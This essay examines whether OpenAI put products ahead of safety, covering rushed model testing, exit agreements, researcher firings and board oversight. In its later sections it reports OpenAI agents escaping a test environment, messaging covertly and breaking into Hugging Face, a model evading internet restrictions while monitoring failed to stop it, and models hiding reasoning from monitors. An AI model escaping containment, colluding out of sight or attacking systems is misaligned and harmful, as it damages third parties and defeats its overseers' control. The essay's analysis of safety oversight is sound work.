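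But no fallback could help with a problem that the testers were too rushed to notice. According to one of Kahn and colleagues' sources, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o might score High on persuasion, which OpenAI had rated Medium. If the researcher was right, the framework should have blocked the release until better safeguards lowered the score.

OpenAI answered that the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests. That is plausible, because a High rating required the model to be as persuasive as someone who could sway a whole country. OpenAI also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. This argument is weaker, because people whom a chatbot has subtly persuaded may not know it, so a lack of complaints is little evidence of how persuasive the model is.

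Neither report describes an injury that longer tests would have prevented. The framework's categories were also narrow. For example, they did not cover the risk of lonely or distressed users becoming dependent on a chatbot, so even a month of these tests might have missed it.

The rushed testing supports Leike's charge that safety processes came second to products, because the tests had to fit a fixed launch date. It did not in itself break OpenAI's rules, which set no minimum time for testing. It is also hard to blame on Microsoft or on a misunderstanding, because OpenAI chose the date and its own staff asked for more time and didn't get it.

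### How far the early cases support Leike

Leike wrote about "the past years", and the three cases fall in 2022, 2023 and 2024. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said in a podcast interview that before GPT-4o he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date.

OpenAI did not always put product deadlines first. Kahn and colleagues reported that Murati had sometimes delayed earlier models when safety teams asked for more time, even though the commercial teams objected. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 to refuse some dangerous requests after outside testing, and it held back features of GPT-4o. The anonymous sources do not say how often Murati stepped in or how long the delays lasted, so it's impossible to tell whether the safety or commercial teams usually prevailed.

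Still, the early cases fit Leike's description fairly well. OpenAI had safety reviews, and people worked hard on them, but the companies sometimes went ahead without them. In May 2024, safety staff could not move a launch date that OpenAI had chosen for publicity.

### o1 and testing since 2024

Anything OpenAI did after 17 May 2024 cannot make Leike's statement true or false, though it can show whether the company changed.

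The first major complaint came four months later, over o1, a model designed for harder reasoning problems. OpenAI released it on 12 September 2024 in a preview version and a smaller version for mathematics and coding. A source told Kahn and colleagues that some staff thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough. Altman pushed for a quick release, largely to impress investors in a funding round that would value the company at $150 billion, and many teams under Murati objected without success. The post-training team, which makes a model more helpful and safer, normally finishes before a release, but it was still refining o1 weeks after the launch.

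OpenAI disputed much of the article and sent a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sit on the board committee that can delay releases. They said the release of o1 "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations". The details of the dispute come mainly from one anonymous source, who mixed complaints about safety with complaints that o1 was a poor product. The article does not mention any harm to users. The evidence that o1's safety review was rushed is therefore weaker than the evidence for GPT-4o, where a member of OpenAI's own preparedness team agreed that time had been short.

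The best evidence on testing time in 2025 is unfavourable to OpenAI. That April, the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that the company was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had previously taken months. Shorter tests are not always worse, because a computer can run in hours what would take people weeks. The framework that OpenAI published the same month allowed for automated tests to keep up with more frequent model updates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. But automated tests mostly find problems that somebody has already thought to test for, and people looking for unexpected behaviour need time with the finished model.

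Kolter gave a more favourable account at the trial. He testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and said, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." As an AI safety researcher he is well qualified to judge, but he joined the board in August 2024, so he had no experience there of the period Leike described.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, Axios reported. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI linked its new safeguards to an unreleased model's breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to signs that another model, Astra, was close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first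 model to reach that threshold, and set stronger safeguards for its release.

These pauses are the clearest public sign since Leike left that a safety finding can delay OpenAI's main work. They came after a breach that a pre-release review could not have prevented, because the model was still in testing. The Deployment Safety Board and the 2023 release rules concentrated on the point when a model reaches customers, but by 2026 OpenAI's models could do damage before then.

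## Safety culture and the freedom to object

Leike complained about OpenAI's safety culture as well as its safety processes. Written rules can specify who reviews a model, but habits and priorities do more to determine whether a tester dares to ask for another week of testing and whether her manager listens. Other dangerous industries have studied these habits for decades, and their work offers some ways to judge Leike's claim.

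### An idea from the nuclear industry

The term "safety culture" comes from a 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. On 26 April that year, operators at the Soviet power station ran an electrical test with several safety systems switched off, and the reactor exploded. In 1992 INSAG moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's designers and the Soviet authorities. Engineers at a similar plant in Lithuania had found in 1983 that inserting the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The designers had not fixed this flaw by 1986, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger.

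In 1991 INSAG defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that make it an overriding priority that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined it in 2011 as the values and behaviour that follow from a shared commitment to "emphasize safety over competing goals". Both bodies want the response to match the danger, so they don't expect a plant to shut down over every worry. Matching the response to the danger is harder with AI because experts disagree so much about how dangerous it is.

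The commission also listed traits of a healthy safety culture. Three of them suggest questions about OpenAI:

- When safety conflicts with a deadline or with revenue, which gives way?
- Can staff raise concerns without risking their pay or their jobs?
- Do the people in charge hear about problems accurately and in time, and do they fix them?

### From research to products

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI, including the risk that a few companies would control most of the world's AI capability. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness on 7 May 2026. She testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she worked there, the Piedmont Exedra reported. She also worried that the directors who joined after the board crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. When OpenAI closed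 her team in late 2024, she could have looked for another job there but saw none that would let her continue her work. About half the team left the company.

Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that developing commercial AI products took a lot of computing power, like that OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. But she said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That is debatable, because Leike complained that his team had too little compute, and an OpenAI without investors or products would have had far less to share out. Campbell also conceded that Musk's company, xAI, probably had an inferior approach to safety. This counts in OpenAI's favour, but Leike had not compared OpenAI with its rivals.

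Her testimony supports Leike's claim about the company's direction. It gives weaker support to his claim about safety, because a company can do less research and sell more products without becoming careless, and the reports of her testimony do not describe a particular occasion when OpenAI put a product ahead of safety.

Leike apparently objected in writing while he worked at OpenAI. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, reports that he told the board the company was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else". The summary gives no date for the message but mentions it alongside the directors' discovery that Altman had misreported safety approvals. If the quotation is accurate, Leike had this complaint before he left and did not invent it to please Anthropic. But it is a single second-hand sentence without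 its context, so it is better evidence of what he believed than of what OpenAI did.

Some evidence suggests that safety was not the board's main reason for dismissing Altman. Toner testified that the board was not primarily worried about ChatGPT's safety, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. The directors were concerned about Altman's leadership and his relationships with investors. Murati's testimony that Altman sowed "chaos" was also a complaint about management. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024, according to OpenAI's summary, that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

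The board crisis is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's products were unsafe, but it does not show that the company's culture was sound, since Murati had told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*).

The clearest case of OpenAI putting safety before a product is its decision to shelve the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, this happened around the start of October 2026, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A good safety culture should produce decisions like this, though this one came more than two years after Leike's thread.

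### Vested equity in exchange for silence

On the day Leike posted his thread, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing staff choose between their freedom to criticise the company and equity they had already earned. The arrangement worked like this:

1. OpenAI paid employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. The units vested in stages, and normally an employee keeps whatever has vested.
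2. People who left received a release agreement, in which they gave up legal claims against the company. Under OpenAI's terms, they had to sign it within 60 days or lose their vested units.
3. The agreement included a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise OpenAI and had no end date. They also had to keep the agreement itself secret.
4. OpenAI controlled who could take part in its occasional share sales. Since the company was not listed on a stock exchange, a former employee whom it excluded could own valuable equity and have no way to turn it into cash.

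Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, refused to sign. He told Roose he had been prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Few people could afford to do that, and those who signed could not explain why they were keeping quiet.

Altman responded on 18 May 2024 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign the exit documents. He admitted that the documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, said he had not known about it, and called this "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed" as head of the company. A few days later, Piper published company documents from April 2023 that Altman had signed and that allowed equity to be cancelled. Chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely, so the signature does not prove that he knew about the provision, but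 he was responsible for the documents either way.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It released them from their non-disparagement clauses, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. In July, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected their right to do so, and published the policy in October 2024.

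The exit agreements are the best-documented evidence about freedom to object at OpenAI, because the evidence comes from the company's own documents and Altman admitted the main point. The agreements also date from the period Leike described. However, the clause bound people after they left, so it does not show that OpenAI punished employees for objecting. Leike himself remained an executive despite having disagreed with the leadership for "quite some time".

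Staff had objected openly in earlier years too. When OpenAI set up its for-profit business in 2019, Miles Brundage, who later led AGI readiness work there, wrote that he was reassured that "so many others at the org" had already raised concerns. He added, "Ultimately this is a matter of culture." Obsolete's *End of an Era* reproduced the passage when he resigned in 2024.

By then, according to Kokotajlo, objecting had become harder. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that people who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what they could publish. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company considered "rigorous debate" about AI risks crucial. Kokotajlo's claim is about publication, which companies commonly review. It would be more serious if OpenAI had also discouraged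 staff from discussing these risks internally.

### Dismissals over sharing information

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, made that more serious accusation. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel two months later, he said he had written a memo calling the company's security inadequate, shared it with some of the directors after a security incident, and then received a formal warning from human resources. OpenAI fired him over a different document, which he had sent to outside researchers for comment, but he said the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure. If Aschenbrenner is right, the company penalised him for taking a safety problem to the board that was supposed to oversee it. That would be a clear failure of safety culture, but the claim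 rests on his account, which OpenAI disputes.

A similar dispute arose in autumn 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) says that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, by 2 October, and mentions reports that some material had gone to an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

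The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

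The two accounts may be closer than they seem. Researchers could break a real confidentiality rule while trying to make AI safer, and a company could apply such a rule more strictly to people who had become inconvenient. OpenAI has good reasons to protect its secrets, especially while it is worried about the security of its models, but it has not said what the researchers shared. Joshua Achiam, who was the company's chief futurist until July, argued that this was the crucial point. He did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such drastic and potentially damaging action, according to an October 2026 article by the Chinese technology site ifanr.

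The effect on other staff depends only partly on who is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who can't tell which rule the three broke may decide it is safer not to talk to outside evaluators, even when that is part of the job. OpenAI could reduce that risk without revealing secrets by explaining which channel the researchers should have used.

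### Whether bad news reached the people in charge

The former directors complained mainly that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety approvals. Tasha McCauley, who had joined the board in 2018 and voted to fire him, said in a video deposition that the nonprofit structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. The Piedmont Exedra reported that she also testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty.

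If McCauley was right about the copying, the problem went beyond Altman's relationship with the directors, because a safety warning may pass through several managers before it reaches the top. Altman disputed the accusation of dishonesty. The ordinary route through the chief executive failed, but the directors still learned a good deal because senior staff brought them their worries and, apparently, Leike wrote to them.

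A different weakness appeared in 2026, when a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access even though OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face breach. According to ifanr, the monitoring system alerted employees but failed to shut the model down automatically, which it was designed to do.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson cited these failures in explaining why he left OpenAI. He had led transparency work on its safety team and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he argued that the problem was cultural, so new rules and laws would not be enough. A week later, he told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety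 lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's "culture is broken".

Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, finds out what goes wrong and fixes it. OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", he wrote, but this method guarantees occasional failures, which get worse as the models become more capable. Eventually one could be so bad that nobody could recover from it. He cited a warning from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, that there was a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If that is true, Robinson argued, companies must get things nearly right the first time.

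He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants and busy airports, which use several layers of protection and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but thought the company, which "sprints from one launch to the next", gave them too little room to be careful.

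Much of this matches Leike's complaint, and Robinson was in a good position to judge whether better rules would have solved the problem because he had written many of the rules. He joined OpenAI around the spring of 2023, so he was there for about the last year of Leike's time at the company. But the failures he used as examples came from 2026, so they provide little evidence about the culture in 2024.

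His comparison with nuclear power also has limits. The nuclear industry learned much of its safety culture from accidents, including Chernobyl, so it too improved by trial and error. Its engineers also understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large AI model. Robinson accepted part of this. He thought researchers needed a new science of alignment before anyone built much stronger models, partly because models may already be able to recognise a test and behave differently during it.

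In a statement to Bloomberg reported by Constantin, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of these measures are technical, and none addresses the complaint about sprinting between launches. Cancelling the Astra launch that same week was a better response, because OpenAI made a real sacrifice.

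Robinson's criticism extended beyond OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, who did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", as quoted in LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026). If he is right, some of what critics describe as OpenAI's culture may come from competition between companies.

### People who leave are not a sample

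Almost all the public criticism comes from former employees, who are more likely than their colleagues to have been unhappy. Those who write essays about it are an even less typical group. Two invented companies with 1,000 employees each show how misleading a count of critics can be:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees worried about safety culture | 100 | 400 |
| Share of them who leave and speak out | 20% | 2% |
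| Public critics | 20 | 8 |

Company B has four times as many worried employees but fewer than half as many public critics. Its staff might be quieter because they have equity to lose, have signed non-disparagement clauses or hope to change the company from within. So we can't conclude from a run of public resignations that most of OpenAI's staff agree with Leike, or from the relative quiet before May 2024 that they were content.

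OpenAI's defenders can point to employees' support for their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter calling for his return and most threatened to quit if he did not return. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in June 2024 that most employees seemed content under the new board and that jobs at the company were still highly sought after.

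The letter's many signatures are weaker evidence of a good safety culture than they appear. Campbell testified that she signed because she feared OpenAI would collapse and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Brundage was one of the earliest to sign, and he later left too. Signing was also not secret, so employees had to consider what their colleagues would think if their names were missing.

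Kokotajlo estimated to Goldman that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. This estimate is more useful than a list of critics because it includes people who left without complaining in public. He could not speak for all their reasons, and some may have left for better offers, since AI companies compete hard for such researchers. He also had friends who stayed, and some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

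Many people also distrust critics who have grown rich at the company they criticise. After Robinson's essay, some readers on the forum Hacker News joked that former employees discover their consciences once their equity has vested, and another wanted such authors to disclose their holdings. Disclosure would be useful, but people who still own OpenAI shares have a financial reason to praise the company, while those who have sold them have the money to speak frankly. One of Robinson's defenders pointed out that a critic's claims can be true even if the critic needed money to speak freely.

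Selection bias matters less for specific claims that other people can check. The terms of the exit agreements, for example, were the same however unhappy the person who leaked them was. Selection bias matters much more for general judgements, such as that safety had taken a back seat or that the culture is broken, because people with the opposite impression had less reason to write about it.

### No survey and no audit

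An anonymous survey of all employees would largely avoid this problem, and an independent audit could check their answers against the company's records. OpenAI appears never to have published either kind of review of its safety culture.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football into the reactor's lid. The plant's owner concluded that managers had put production ahead of safety, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required annual independent assessments of the plant's safety culture for five years. A similar assessment at OpenAI could ask staff whether they had ever held back a concern, then compare their answers across teams and years.

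The published substitutes are much weaker. *The OpenAI Files*, a long report from June 2025, is a convenient compilation rather than an audit. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, assembled it from legal complaints, social media posts, open letters and news stories. Much of the material was already public, as Nolan noted, and treating the report as independent evidence would count Leike's thread twice. WilmerHale had more access, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people, but it was examining why the board fired Altman, and OpenAI published only a summary of its findings.

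METR's detailed August 2026 report on the Hugging Face breach came closer to an outside audit of OpenAI's safety culture. OpenAI invited METR to investigate this serious failure, but the report covered one incident, not the culture of the whole company. A fuller audit would depend on employees talking openly to outsiders, and some may be less willing to do that after the October dismissals.

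## Whether OpenAI was preparing for AGI

Leike wrote that he was concerned OpenAI was not on course to get security, monitoring, alignment and several other areas right for its next generations of models. This is harder to check than his other charges, such as his complaint that his team was short of GPUs, because there is no agreed measure of being "ready" and AGI did not exist when he wrote.

It may also not be obvious when AGI arrives. In 2026 Altman said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by members of two advocacy groups that criticised the company's restructuring. Someone with a stricter definition of AGI could look at the same system and say that OpenAI still had years to prepare.

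### Four markers

Leike's thread suggests some narrower tests. Security and monitoring are on his list of areas that needed more work. Staffing is a rough measure of the "bandwidth" he wanted OpenAI to spend on those eight areas. Another test is the power to stop a release, which a "safety-first" company would need.

| Marker | What a company that was getting ready would have |
|---|---|
| Security | Systems that keep thieves out and keep models under test in |
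| Monitoring | Staff who find out quickly when a model misbehaves, and can shut it down |
| Staffing | Enough people working on future models, under leaders who stay long enough to finish something |
| Power to stop a release | Someone outside the product teams who can hold back a model, and does so when necessary |

A company could do well on all four markers and still build a system it could not control, because there is no accepted test of whether a very capable model is aligned. The markers are better for showing that a company is not ready. If OpenAI couldn't keep a model inside its test environment, it would be hard to argue that the company was ready for a much stronger one.

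All the evidence below comes from after May 2024, when OpenAI could still change course.

### A board committee that can delay a model

On 28 May 2024, 11 days after the thread, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee. Its first members were Altman and three outside directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices and could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to review practices he was responsible for as chief executive.

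In September, OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight body of the board, with Zico Kolter as its chair. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman gave up his seat.

The committee's legal position became stronger in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for 20 concessions. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit and can require the business to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. When the directors of the business decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, so he has no duty to those shareholders.

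On paper, this is much better than the arrangement in May 2024, when directors could overrule the chief executive but no committee was responsible for looking for reasons to do so.

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". At other times, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also held up a release. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back.

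His testimony shows that the committee's power to delay models is real, which no one could show for the Deployment Safety Board in its early years. But OpenAI has not said publicly which two models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Outsiders also can't judge the committee by the number of delays alone, because two delays would be a perfect record if only two models needed more work, but would mean it missed eight if ten did.

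Not For Private Gain questioned whether the committee could find such problems. Its members are part-time directors, and by September 2026 there was no public sign that it had its own staff. Without staff, it would depend on the company for most of its information, which was also the old board's weakness. Apart from Kolter, every director of the nonprofit also sat on the board of the business. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general that it would appoint a second director to serve only the nonprofit by late October 2026, but it had not named one by September.

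Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may not reflect how he sees the committee. But "grantmaking organization" would be a strange description of a body that is supposed to check whether the business is ensuring safety.

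### Brundage's two questions

The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Part of its work went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, but Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not say where the rest of the team would go.

In a Substack post about his departure, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. People often quote this as confirmation of what Leike had said five months earlier. But Brundage added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial, and he treated whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time as a separate question. He didn't answer that question, saying only that the remaining gaps were large enough for him to spend the rest of his career on AI policy.

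Leike's complaint was that OpenAI was not on course to be ready for AGI. A company that is not ready two years before AGI arrives may still be at an early stage of preparing. Brundage's statement is good evidence that OpenAI was unready in 2024, and its leaders apparently accepted this, but it supports Leike's forecast only a little.

### Teams and leaders since 2024

A month before Brundage left, Altman created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI closed it in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam left that July.

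Several news reports, including The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, mistakenly counted this as the end of the Superalignment team's successor. The closed team's name makes that mistake easy. Platformer described its job as promoting the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is different from working out how to control a superintelligent system. OpenAI lost a small group that might have reminded colleagues of the mission, but the closure is weak evidence of how much alignment research the company was doing.

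In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised the much larger part of its staff that works on safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, under Glaese. Maxwell Zeff, who saw the memo, reported it in Wired.

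Safety was not independent of research even before July. The Information had reported in the spring that safety already answered to Chen. The July change put safety and research one level lower, under a single vice president.

Chen gave two reasons. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had fallen greatly, so the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

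The second reason is a good one. The people who tested GPT-4o had about a week with the finished model and could not move the launch date. A safety researcher who helps plan a model months earlier can ask for a change while it is still easy to make. Glaese also came from alignment, so OpenAI did not put someone from the product side in charge of safety.

Critics, however, argued that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product than one that reports separately, The Next Web noted. If Glaese has to get a model finished and also decide whether it needs another month of safety work, her two duties can conflict. OpenAI could guard against this by making sure her staff can take disagreements to Kolter's committee, whose members do not have a model to finish.

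Chen's first reason, that OpenAI had sped up its training and releases and this had made safety work harder, is more worrying for anyone who shared Leike's concern. His remedy in the memo was to reorganise the safety teams. In the same week, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and said it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

A month later, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, though the company and the Financial Times agree on much of what happened. Separate leaders now handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, and all report to Jain. Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture, though OpenAI could answer that Jain does. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) first repeated the report that the team had been disbanded, then corrected it. Engadget's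 understanding was that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness.

Even by OpenAI's account, turnover was high. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over preparedness in July 2024 and gave it up in 2025 to work on healthcare applications. Scandinaro was no longer in the job by August 2026. Safety systems had three heads in about two years. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. OpenAI was replacing many other senior people at the time, including its chief revenue officer. But preparing for AGI takes years, and a new leader needs time to learn what the last one had planned.

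### What 200 people can show

Kolter's estimate that about 200 people worked on safety is the best figure on OpenAI's side. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a live report from the courtroom, lists the groups he described:

- safety systems, which builds guardrails and runs evaluations
- preparedness
- alignment, which helps to train models to act in line with human values
- model policy, which writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave
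- other teams that carry out investigations

When lawyers asked about the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, Kolter said that other teams were doing some of those two teams' research. This fits the account of Roon, the OpenAI employee who described a large alignment team with plenty of compute.

A company with 200 safety staff has not given up on safety, but it is hard to tell whether OpenAI has more of them than it used to. Leike told Filan in July 2023 that more than a hundred people, and possibly hundreds, were involved in aligning the company's current models, not counting the Superalignment team. If Kolter was counting the same kind of work, the number may hardly have changed in three years, while OpenAI grew several times larger. If he used a stricter definition, the number may have grown a lot.

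Kolter's total of 200 also combines people who keep current versions of ChatGPT from helping with crimes and people who study systems that don't exist yet. Leike's forecast was mainly about the second kind of work. Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 people were working on AGI safety in August 2024 could be correct even if the total is 200. To judge staffing, an outsider would want to know how many of the 200 work on future models, how much compute they have, and whether anyone has to follow their advice, none of which can be worked out from the total.

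### Security and monitoring in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's models gave the company a practical test of the other two markers in 2026, when they broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain assembled this sequence from documents by OpenAI and others:

- **12 May:** AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin to exchange messages on an improvised message board. This was also the day Kolter testified. An OpenAI team noticed such messages that month but did not understand their significance.
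- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to one of its cybersecurity evaluations. They advise that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it, which happens to wipe the message board.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes the evaluations, and the agents find another way to communicate. They later spend a weekend attacking Hugging Face, taking more than 17,000 separate actions.
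- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack. Only then does OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI says so publicly.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. They copied several of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems and read hundreds of its stored credentials, so OpenAI had failed to protect itself as well as Hugging Face.

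OpenAI's security was therefore not ready for a model the company had already built. Its monitoring was arguably worse. The company had tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and switching them on required no scientific breakthrough, but it has acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

This was partly bad luck, since the agents used a previously unknown software vulnerability. OpenAI was also testing how well its models could hack, and any such test carries some danger. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organisations' systems after their developers accidentally left them in environments without proper isolation. Not For Private Gain nonetheless considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact.

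OpenAI said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. It is not public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody had, the committee's power to stop a release was of little use, because these models caused the damage before OpenAI asked to release them.

OpenAI had also set itself a deadline for preparation. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it left out the safeguards for models at the Critical level and promised to update the document before any model reached that level. When it confirmed on 1 September 2026 that Astra had done so, the update was still unfinished. Pausing some training in August was responsible, but OpenAI still missed its deadline. This is probably the clearest evidence for Leike's forecast, because OpenAI chose both the task and the deadline itself, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone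 else's idea of readiness.

### "An Alien Mind"

Jakub Pachocki replaced Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist in the week Leike resigned. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published on the company's website five days after the Astra announcement, he wrote that he was concerned "no one is prepared" for what would follow if machine intelligence kept rising quickly. He expected that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

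He explained why current methods of alignment might not keep up. Developers mainly use two:

1. They reward a model during training for behaving in line with written principles. This works well in ordinary cases, but a model may not apply the principles to situations it never met in training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to a rule against manipulating people, for example, while breaking into computers.
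2. They steer a model towards the better-behaved parts of the text it first learned from. If they then train it hard enough on very difficult tasks, it can learn to bend its good intentions to get the task done.

Because neither method is reliable, developers need to check what a model is doing. OpenAI's main approach has been chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If developers base rewards only on the final result, the model gains nothing in training by leaving a bad plan out of its reasoning, so monitors can catch the plan there.

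Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He hoped researchers could fix some of these problems, perhaps by also reading the models' internal activity.

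He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He wanted governments or independent auditors to enforce shared safety standards, and said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

Leike's list included alignment and monitoring. In 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist agreed that the work in these two areas was not where it needed to be. Few people were better placed to judge the state of OpenAI's research, and he had reason to give a more positive assessment because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

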